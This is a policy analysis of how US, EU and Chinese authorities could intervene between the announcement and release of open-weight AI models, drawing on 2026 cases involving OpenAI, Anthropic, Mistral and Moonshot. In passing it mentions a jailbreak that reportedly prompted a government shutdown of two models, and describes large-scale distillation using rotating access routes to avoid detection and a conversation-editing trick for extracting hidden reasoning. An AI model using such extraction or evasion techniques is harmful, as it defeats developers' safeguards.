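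The exemption appears to have still been in place in December. The administration's main addition has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Several of the six, including OpenAI and Nvidia, have published open weights. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones concerns publishing weights.

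This is a little backwards, because the government has arranged to look early at models that developers can still fix after launch, but not at those they can't.

### Notice without a veto

The US government has required more of developers in the past. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to share the results of their safety tests, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A later president could probably restore the requirement, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force.

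Two states have passed laws that partly fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. "Deploy" includes making the model available for others to use, so the report is due by the time hosted access opens. A substantially modified version needs a new report.

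New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. An earlier version would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Neither state can block a release on the basis of what the developer's report contains. A report published on the day hosted access opens would still give outsiders something to read before the weights are released.

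### Two closed models in June 2026

The US government showed in June how much it can do, with very little law, while a developer still controls access to a model.

On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners and shared the partners' details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. The company said this arrangement should not become permanent practice, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the delay.

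The voluntary framework did not yet exist, so OpenAI was complying with only a request. It had good reason to comply, because it was negotiating with the administration over how future launches would work and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An American company about to release open weights would be under similar pressure, and a 13-day delay would work as well for a download as for an API.

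Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, in the second week of June. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

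According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with the former White House official Chris McGuire, the decision was apparently triggered by a jailbreak (a way of getting round the model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive raised with the administration by phone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

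A second letter on 26 June restored access for some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where federal rules normally appear.

All of these steps worked because the models ran on servers their developers controlled. The last column below shows what each step would do to a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

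| Step | Effect on the closed model | Effect on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, 26 June | Nobody else can use it until 9 July | None |
| Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide | None on existing copies |
| Commerce admits trusted partners, 26 June | Some US organisations get Mythos 5 back | None, since anyone could already run it |
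| Anthropic adds safeguards to Fable 5, 1 July | Every user gets the safer version | Only people who choose the new version get it |

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, announced but not yet released when the letter of 12 June arrived, Anthropic would still have had the only copies. It could have released the model nineteen days later, with new safeguards in place. If the letter had arrived a day after the upload, Anthropic could have done little except delete its own download page.

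### The rule on published technology

According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" notice under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Such a notice lets Commerce tell one company that a particular export needs a licence without first writing a general rule. The essay raises the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The government should have an easier case with weights, because a company that sends a file abroad has fairly clearly exported something.

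But the regulations only reach items that are "subject to" them, and they exclude published technology and software. Section 734.7 treats something as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a website open to everyone is one of the listed ways. After a developer posts its weights, then, Commerce has very little left to license. (A licence like K3's, which makes large hosts sign a separate agreement, might give Commerce an argument that the weights don't fully qualify.)

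The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule on AI required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An American developer with a closed model above that threshold needed permission to send the weights to a single customer in many countries, but could have published them to the whole world without it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open models outside the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

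Before publication, the weights are still private, so in principle the export regulations cover them. It is much less clear whether the regulations cover the upload itself. Under the Commerce Department's older guidance, researchers could send an unpublished paper to a foreign editor without a licence, because the regulations did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. An upload to Hugging Face fits that description fairly well.

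Commerce could reply that a letter to a specific company overrides general guidance, and nobody has tested this in court. A developer that received such a letter would probably hold the weights back while its lawyers argued, since a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. An uncertain legal claim might therefore be enough for a government that only wants to delay a release by a few weeks.

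Commerce can also change the exclusion, which is part of its own regulations. It did so in 2020, when it took over most firearms exports from the State Department. It added an exception that keeps files under control even after someone posts them online, if a 3D printer or milling machine can use them to make a firearm. Its rule for encryption is milder. For years, people who published encryption source code had to email the government the web address, and those who publish non-standard cryptography still must. Commerce could write either kind of rule for model weights, though the stricter kind would certainly be challenged in court.

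Khawam's article in *Lawfare* argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Just Security lists him as a former State Department lawyer, now at the Law Reform Institute, who has advised on export controls. He starts from the premise that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. On that view, the developer's server just before the upload is an obvious chokepoint, and the last point where a government can reach every copy through one company. The supply of chips is another, and it remains one after publication for a model as big as K3, which needs dozens of accelerators.

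Requiring a licence for foreign recipients would in practice ban open publication. A public download page has no better way of checking nationality than Anthropic had, and a page that did check would no longer be open. Just Security makes the same objection to export controls on open models in general, and adds that they would do little about misuse at home. An American official using export law between announcement and release could therefore only block open publication entirely or let it go ahead.

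### Free speech and the printed gun

An order blocking a model's release entirely raises a First Amendment issue. American courts call an order that prevents speech in advance a prior restraint, and they presume it unconstitutional. The government's best-known attempt to get such an order failed in 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government did get an order in 1979 against a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar material.

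Lawyers disagree about whether model weights are speech. The nearest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm in the 1990s. The State Department refused him permission, but a district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech. A Lawfare essay that describes the case argues that the ruling is unlikely to help model developers, because people can read and write source code, while weights are numbers that nobody reads. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expression and arguing that courts should apply strict scrutiny. That test requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means.

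Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even so, they classify restrictions on releasing an open model as an administrative prior restraint, meaning one imposed by a licensing office instead of a judge. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor in such a licensing system to decide quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing system from the start, because it is unclear whether weights are speech.

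Duties to test or report are easier to defend in court than a ban. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that weights may have some constitutional protection, but argues that this doesn't make safety laws unconstitutional in general. A two-week delay for a named test should also be easier to defend than an open-ended one, because it restricts less and has a fixed end.

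American courts have dealt with dangerous files that had an announced release date. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, first posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol in May 2013. Within days the State Department told it to take them down under the rules on arms exports. People had downloaded the plans about 100,000 times by then. The company sued on free-speech grounds. In 2016 a federal appeals court declined to let it republish the plans while the case continued, because of the government's interest in national security.

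The government then reversed its position. In a settlement in the summer of 2018, it agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files, and the company announced that it would post them on 1 August. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued on 30 July. The next day a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, suspended the State Department's permission, which made posting the files illegal again. He extended the order in late August.

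This case is an imperfect model for acting between announcement and release. The lawsuit came two days before the deadline and the order one day before, but the company had already uploaded the files on 27 July, five days early. Pennsylvania officials said that about 1,000 people had downloaded plans for an AR-15 rifle by that Sunday, and copies from 2013 had been circulating for years. The order made the company take the files off its site and probably slowed their spread. After the August ruling, the company's founder began selling the plans by mail within the United States, which the judge had said was still legal.

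The case shows that a court can act within a day. The judge accepted that his order limited the company's speech but found the danger of untraceable guns more serious. The case also shows that an announced date does little to bind a company that wants to publish, since Defense Distributed uploaded early.

The case is a weaker precedent for model weights than it seems. The states won on procedural grounds, mainly because the State Department had lifted its restriction without giving Congress the required notice. The judge could restore an old rule that already banned the files from the open internet. No American rule bans publishing weights, so someone would have to create a restriction between the announcement and the release, and then defend it.

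### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3. Mistral Large 4 arrived two months later, so the period between its announcement and release was one of the first in which a European regulator had enforcement powers over a European flagship model.

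The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens, which is not a lot for a model of its size. Large 4 has probably crossed it too, since the research group Epoch AI put Mistral Large 2, from 2024, at about 2 × 10²⁵.

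A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so this notice can arrive months before anyone announces a model. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because measures are harder to carry out after release. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

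Open-source developers are exempt from some paperwork, mainly technical documentation, unless their model has systemic risk. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Mistral requires one from anyone who offers Large 4 as a service. Large 4 would therefore probably not qualify even if it were too small to have systemic risk.

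The Act ties most of these duties to "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business. The preamble mentions both APIs and direct downloads as ways of doing this. On that reading, Mistral placed Large 4 on the market on 6 October, when it opened the preview, not on the 29th, when it released the weights. The Act's full powers therefore apply during the gap, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

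Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows one way to comply with the Act. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. The report sets out the risks they found, what they did about them and why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. Signatories that supply a shorter interim report can take up to 15 more working days to deliver the full one. Counting from 6 October, that extension ran out on 27 October, the day Mistral had planned to publish the weights. A signatory in that position could deliver its full report and publish its weights on the same day, and the AI Office would have had only the interim report to read until then.

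Large 4 also became much better at coding between the preview and the published weights. Under the Code, a signatory should update its report before offering a deliberately changed model if the change undermines the report's reasoning. The coding improvement may well do that. Releasing the weights can too, because an argument that relies on monitoring and filters doesn't hold for people who run the model themselves. So Mistral arguably had a second duty, to update its report just before releasing the weights. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it did, because the AI Office doesn't have to publish what it receives.

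If the Commission were worried about a model, it could demand documents and evaluate the model itself, through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. If its evaluation raised a serious and well-founded concern, it could ask for stronger safeguards. It could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A restriction imposed before release could stop the upload, but a recall after release could not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded.

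A developer doesn't need approval before it publishes a model, but a regulator that wants to restrict one has to gather evidence and hear the company's side. Three weeks is very little time for that unless the work starts with the early notice. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of how governments treat open-weight models which was written before the Commission's powers took effect, concludes that current frameworks are not equipped for systems that nobody can recall after release. The Act gives the Commission more power than that conclusion suggests, but its staff can use it in time only if they are ready before the announcement.

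### China

Moonshot is subject to Chinese law, which already required a filing before K3 reached the Chinese public. Rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before it launches a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. Under the accompanying standard, the model is expected to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, many of which are political.

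This duty applies to services offered to the public, so Moonshot's app triggers it and the release of weights does not. The rules exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. The duty gives officials an early look at most important models, but they check mainly for forbidden content and would learn little from a good result about a model's abilities in hacking or biology.

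In July, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about tighter export controls, which might limit the transfer of training data and weights abroad, according to Trivium China's podcast *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. The podcast also noted that President Xi had just reaffirmed China's commitment to open source at the World AI Conference. Moonshot was not among the companies named, and it published K3 on schedule.

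The ministry followed with a draft on 16 October that proposed 40 additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. It took comments until 15 November. The draft would ban the export of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The bans would cover technology that generates malware, as The Indian Express reported, and AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would face restrictions.

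For large models, reports of the draft differ on whether size alone is enough for a model to be covered. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a model that was trained on "important data" and also either has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) presents the data and the size as separate grounds, and adds a third threshold of 10²⁶ operations. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would be covered by size alone on Shivam's account. On the Straits Times' account, it would be covered only if Moonshot had trained it on important data.

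From the announcement until the new list takes effect, companies must register exports of the 40 technologies in advance, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration applies when a company sells or licenses a technology abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases.

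Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro one week later and published the weights on 4 November, so the new registration system was in force for the whole period between announcement and release. Moonshot may have had to register, because offering a public download under a worldwide licence looks much like licensing a technology abroad. Inc. Russia reported that registration covers open weights and does not apply retroactively to K3, but that nobody knew whether it would apply to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the weights on the promised day, so if it had to register, the requirement did not delay the release.

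The draft also excludes open-source technology that is already public, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explained. This resembles the American rule on published technology and raises the same problem, because a model is not yet public before it is uploaded. China's draft at least offers an answer, since The Straits Times reports that open-source exports would get streamlined treatment such as automatic licences. Because the government would always grant these licences, they would work as a notice requirement.

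Commerce's letter to Anthropic restricted the use of a hosted model, while American rules don't restrict published weights. Beijing's draft would do the opposite, regulating the transfer of weights but not access through APIs, websites and apps. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) treats this distinction as central to the proposal. The Chinese approach is more useful for the period between announcement and release, because it would let Moonshot sell access from the first day while requiring officials to decide whether the weights could be released. If the final rules keep automatic licences for open-source models, that decision will usually be a formality. Otherwise, the commerce ministry could stop the next Kimi release by refusing a single licence.

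## Pressure on a foreign developer and on those who distribute its weights

American officials cannot order a company in Beijing to withhold a model's weights. They can threaten it, restrict its trade with Americans, or pressure the American companies that store and run its models. In July 2026 they chose to threaten Moonshot, which still published Kimi K3's weights on the promised day.

### The eleven days before K3's weights came out

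Moonshot announced K3 on Thursday 16 July. In blind tests, developers preferred its front-end code (code for the part of a website that visitors see) to that of every leading US model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

On Friday David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar" and still co-chair of his council of science advisers, used K3 to argue against regulation, including the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But by Monday 20 July, Axios was reporting that K3 had revived attempts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

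On Tuesday, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied rumours that the company had distilled an American model, and credited K3's gains to its own architecture, according to *Open weights, open questions*, ComplexDiscovery's detailed account of the dispute.

On Wednesday 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching US models to avoid detection, as Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reported. He also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to a Reuters report by Chiacu.

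Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned later that day that sanctions and a place on the Entity List would be "on the table" if a Chinese company's distillation amounted to theft, ComplexDiscovery reported. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that he was considering both measures for Moonshot itself. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called Kratsios's claims "entirely unfounded".

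The Commerce Department's export bureau confirmed that week that it was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips. But according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, an official described the talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary. On Thursday, UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on K3's hacking ability.

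American companies were meanwhile lobbying against a ban. On Wednesday, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, asking him not to restrict Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined within a day, and by the following Tuesday it had 77 signatories. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign.

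That same Friday, the Secretary of Homeland Security signed an order removing the products of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, from civilian agencies' computers. The public did not learn of the order until October.

Moonshot published K3's weights on Monday 27 July. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why his company had not signed the letter, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wanted tighter chip controls, safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and action against large-scale distillation.

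The threats gave Moonshot little reason to wait. Bessent was threatening to punish distillation, and holding back the weights would not have changed whether Moonshot had already done it, so the threat would have remained. If anything, a company that expects a listing soon has a reason to publish first. To get a delay, officials would have had to say what they wanted, such as two more weeks, and what they would not do if Moonshot agreed.

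Such an offer fit awkwardly with the administration's policy, which was to accuse Moonshot of theft while defending open-weight models in general. Axios suggested in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that this position could support action against Chinese companies without broad restrictions on open models. Under this position, the administration objected to K3's alleged origins rather than to the publication of its weights. ComplexDiscovery observed at the end of July that the government had so far declined to restrict "the release mechanism itself".

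### Whether Moonshot had time to distil Fable

Several AI researchers doubted the accusation because Moonshot had so little time between Fable's launch and K3's. Fable was unavailable for much of June, though Fortune (2026) described it as "released last month". Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, switched it off on 12 June after the Commerce Department's letter, and restored it on 1 July. Ordinary customers could therefore use it on at most 19 days before Moonshot announced K3, four in June and 15 in July.

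Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of text, normally takes months for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Nineteen days is far too short for that, so Fable's outputs can't have played much part in pretraining.

But a developer can use distilled data in post-training, the shorter stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Suppose Moonshot had collected a million answers from Fable, each 5,000 tokens long. At Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, the answers would have cost about $250,000, plus the cost of the prompts. Fortune reported in July that Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May. Collecting the answers over the 15 days in July would have meant about 46 a minute, which is not many when spread across thousands of accounts.

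Training on that data would also have been quick. The usual estimate of training computation, six times the active parameters times the tokens, gives

$$6 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3 \times 10^{21}$$

operations for one pass through the answers. A cluster of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of its peak speed, could do this in about three hours.

Given the dates, Moonshot can't have built K3 mainly by copying Fable, but it could have used Fable's answers to refine K3 late in development. It would have had to rush, since it also had to test the result and prepare a launch within the same two weeks. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier Claude models, which had been available for longer, though this isn't what Kratsios alleged.

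Access logs, payment records and records of the training data would be better evidence, but Anthropic and Moonshot hold those, so outsiders have had to argue mostly from the timing of events. Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that K3's performance gains came from changes to its architecture. That denial is narrower than it first seems, because it could be true even if Moonshot had trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

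Later evidence makes distillation by Moonshot more likely but doesn't settle whether K3 was distilled from Fable. In September, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with Claude to Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Three US security agencies named Moonshot and five others in an advisory the same month. In late November, an unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot down, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If this is right, Moonshot was routinely distilling American models by the autumn.

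The chip allegation depends on whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips in Thailand. American rules already required a licence to sell such chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it took delivery elsewhere, but mostly did not restrict renting them. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired GB300 servers and accessed GB300s, and renting would explain the access without any illegal purchase. Another unnamed person, who knew about Moonshot's operations, told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers.

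### What the US government did by December

The government seems not to have put Moonshot on the Entity List or sanctioned it by early December. The steps it took, and those that members of Congress proposed, had other targets or worked indirectly.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, public on 19 October | Order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | DeepSeek |
| September | Security agencies' advisory on distillation | Six developers, including Moonshot |
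| 1 October | Bill to ban Chinese models from federal use | Developers the bill calls "foreign entities of concern" |
| 19 October | Sanctions over Google's trade secrets | Five Chinese firms linked to a former Google engineer |
| 19 November | Licences for renting out large overseas clusters | Companies with headquarters in China |
| 23 November | Seven additions to the Entity List | Firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |

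None of these fell between 23 October, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, and 4 November, when it published the weights. On 2 November, Steptoe's weekly *Sanctions Update* (2026) led with Beijing's response to the October sanctions, a draft that would let China's commerce ministry bar foreign companies from investing or trading in China over trade-secret theft. No American measure against Moonshot from those 12 days has come to light. Officials may have been less alarmed the second time, or may have decided to concentrate on chips.

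Sacks also suggested that companies' technical defences could reduce the need for the government to intervene, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a trick that helps extract a model's reasoning, and had closed tens of thousands of accounts. It said these measures cut the reasoning that others could extract by 90% to 99%. They also cost it some revenue and inconvenienced legitimate customers.

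The November rule may hurt Moonshot more than a listing would have. It requires a licence to rent a Chinese company computing power outside the United States if the amount exceeds the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Operators already renting out this much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and Commerce will judge each request separately, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

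The cluster of 750 H100s in the example above could train K3 on a million answers in an afternoon. Pretraining would take far longer. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much computing K3 took, but that cluster would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer limited to a cluster of that size could keep refining its existing models but would struggle to train a new flagship.

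Moonshot seems to expect roughly that. The person who told Reuters about its rented computing said the company thought losing all its overseas computing could stretch the usual six months between major releases to a year or more. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and started looking for capacity in Europe.

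The rule does nothing about K3 or K3.1 Pro, whose weights were already public. It also works too slowly to help once a developer has announced a model, because the training is finished by then, but it affects how soon the next announcement comes.

### The Entity List

Once a company is listed, American companies can't ship goods, software or technology to it without a licence, which Commerce will probably refuse, as The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026) explains. The restriction also applies to American goods already abroad, so a dealer in Singapore needs a licence to resell an American chip to the listed company. It also covers some foreign products made with American technology.

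Adding Chinese labs to the list would not, for the most part, stop Americans from using the labs' models. An American who downloads K3 receives a file from Moonshot, and export controls don't forbid that. ComplexDiscovery likewise concluded that a listing would mainly affect exports, re-exports and transfers. GZERO Media, a news site about world politics, wrote in July that a listing would effectively cut off US access without a licence, which is mostly wrong if it means that Americans could no longer use the models.

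The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, but the company has continued to publish weights on Hugging Face. CAISI, part of the same department, downloaded GLM-5.2 from there to test it. The Straits Times mentioned in October 2026 that Z.ai's models were available through Amazon's cloud.

The claim is partly true, because a listing makes American companies nervous about any dealings with the listed company. It could also hinder preparations for a release. If an American company preparing to host K3 sent Moonshot unpublished code to speed up the model, it would be exporting technology and, after a listing, would need a licence. It would not need one for published open-source code. A listing on 22 July could therefore have made K3 slower or more expensive on some American servers for a while, but Moonshot could still have uploaded the model on 27 July.

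Commerce can list a company quickly once officials agree. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, makes the decision, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. Commerce filed the November addition of seven firms on a Monday for publication that Wednesday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It cited the risk that the firms would divert advanced chips, but did not claim that they had done so. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* identified one of the seven as an Alibaba subsidiary.

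The slowest step is getting officials to agree. The committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but by June 2026 Commerce had still not listed it or the more than 100 other approved companies, because the administration was trying not to raise tensions with Beijing. Commerce had not added anyone to the list for eight months.

A listing over distillation would also be unusual. In March 2025 Commerce listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence because the committee judged that the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The legal standard is broad enough to cover theft from an American company, but officials would have to build that case from Anthropic's records, which is hard to do in 11 days.

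### Financial sanctions

Sanctions would do more to separate Moonshot from American customers. If the Treasury "blocks" a company, it freezes the company's property in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with the company. Americans could not pay for Kimi subscriptions or Moonshot's API, or invest in Moonshot. Foreign banks would probably avoid the company too, for fear of losing their own access to dollars.

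Blocking takes effect as soon as the Treasury announces it, usually without warning, so officials could in principle have used it between 22 and 27 July, but in practice they move slowly. The October sanctions came nine months after a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer at the centre of the case, whom prosecutors had charged in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law aimed at foreigners who steal trade secrets or benefit from the theft. Steptoe's lawyers counted this as only the second use of the law, and the first against Chinese entities.

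That law applies less clearly to distillation than to Ding's case. Ding took confidential material from his employer. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to anyone with an account, so it's hard to call them secret, even if a customer breaks the terms of service by training on them. The reasoning behind an answer is easier to call secret, because developers deliberately hide it from customers. OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract such reasoning from its models.

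It is unclear whether sanctions could stop Americans from downloading the weights. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Congress later amended it so that the president can't use it to restrict, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs, but not model weights, and nobody seems to have tested in court whether the exemption covers them.

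Moonshot's lawyers could cite a September 2020 ruling on TikTok. A federal judge blocked an order that would have removed the app from American app stores, hours before it was due to take effect, partly because he thought it indirectly restricted informational materials. The government could reply that people watch TikTok's videos but don't read model weights. The Treasury also reads the exemption as covering only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. A contract to train Moonshot's next model would fail that test, though a finished model would meet it.

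Even if the exemption covered the download, sanctions on Moonshot would force large American hosts to drop K3 or break its licence, unless the Treasury gave permission. The licence requires these hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, and American companies could not sign one with a blocked party without that permission. A hobbyist, or a small company running the model on its own machines, needs no such agreement.

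American websites might also remove more than the law requires. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency payments. GitHub, which hosted the code, removed it the same day and suspended the developers' accounts. A cryptography professor then put a copy back on GitHub, and a month after the sanctions the Treasury explained that Americans were free to copy the code and post it online.

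Something similar would probably happen if the Treasury sanctioned a developer just before a weight release. Hugging Face might remove the developer's page within hours, whether or not the law required it, and copies would appear elsewhere. Sanctions would cost Moonshot a lot of money, so a credible threat of them might persuade it to wait, but once the Treasury had imposed them, Moonshot would have little more to lose by publishing.

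### Rules on foreign technology in American supply chains

The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology come closest to the ban some people feared in July. Based on a 2019 executive order, they let Commerce prohibit transactions in the United States that involve technology from China and a few other countries if it finds an unacceptable security risk. Unlike a listing, such a prohibition could directly forbid American companies to sell or host K3.

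In June 2024, Commerce used these rules against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky could not sign new American customers after 20 July or send updates after 29 September. Customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most had a good reason to switch. A downloaded copy of K3 would keep working just as well without updates.

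The procedure is also too slow for an 11-day gap. Commerce normally has to notify the companies involved and give them 30 days to respond before making a final decision. The Justice Department referred the Kaspersky case to Commerce in 2021, almost three years before the ban. Because the 2019 order rests on the same emergency-powers law as most sanctions, Commerce would also face the same argument about informational materials.

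A prohibition that Commerce had prepared in advance could keep American cloud companies from ever offering a Chinese model. It would bind companies with a business in the United States, but Moonshot could still publish the model for everyone else.

### Bans on government use

The DeepSeek order is the clearest example of a procurement ban. It bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have, along with other companies' tools that use DeepSeek's models, according to International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions, and separate orders cover national security systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that the secretary must review the order every year.

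DHS worried mainly that employees' prompts would end up on servers in China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's app but a weaker one for banning downloaded weights, which an agency can run on its own machines without sending prompts to anyone. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

Congress may go further. The bill of 1 October would ban federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named developers, including Moonshot, or "derivative models", which others have made by fine-tuning, merging or distilling those developers' models. Zhou reported in mid-October that neither bill had become law.

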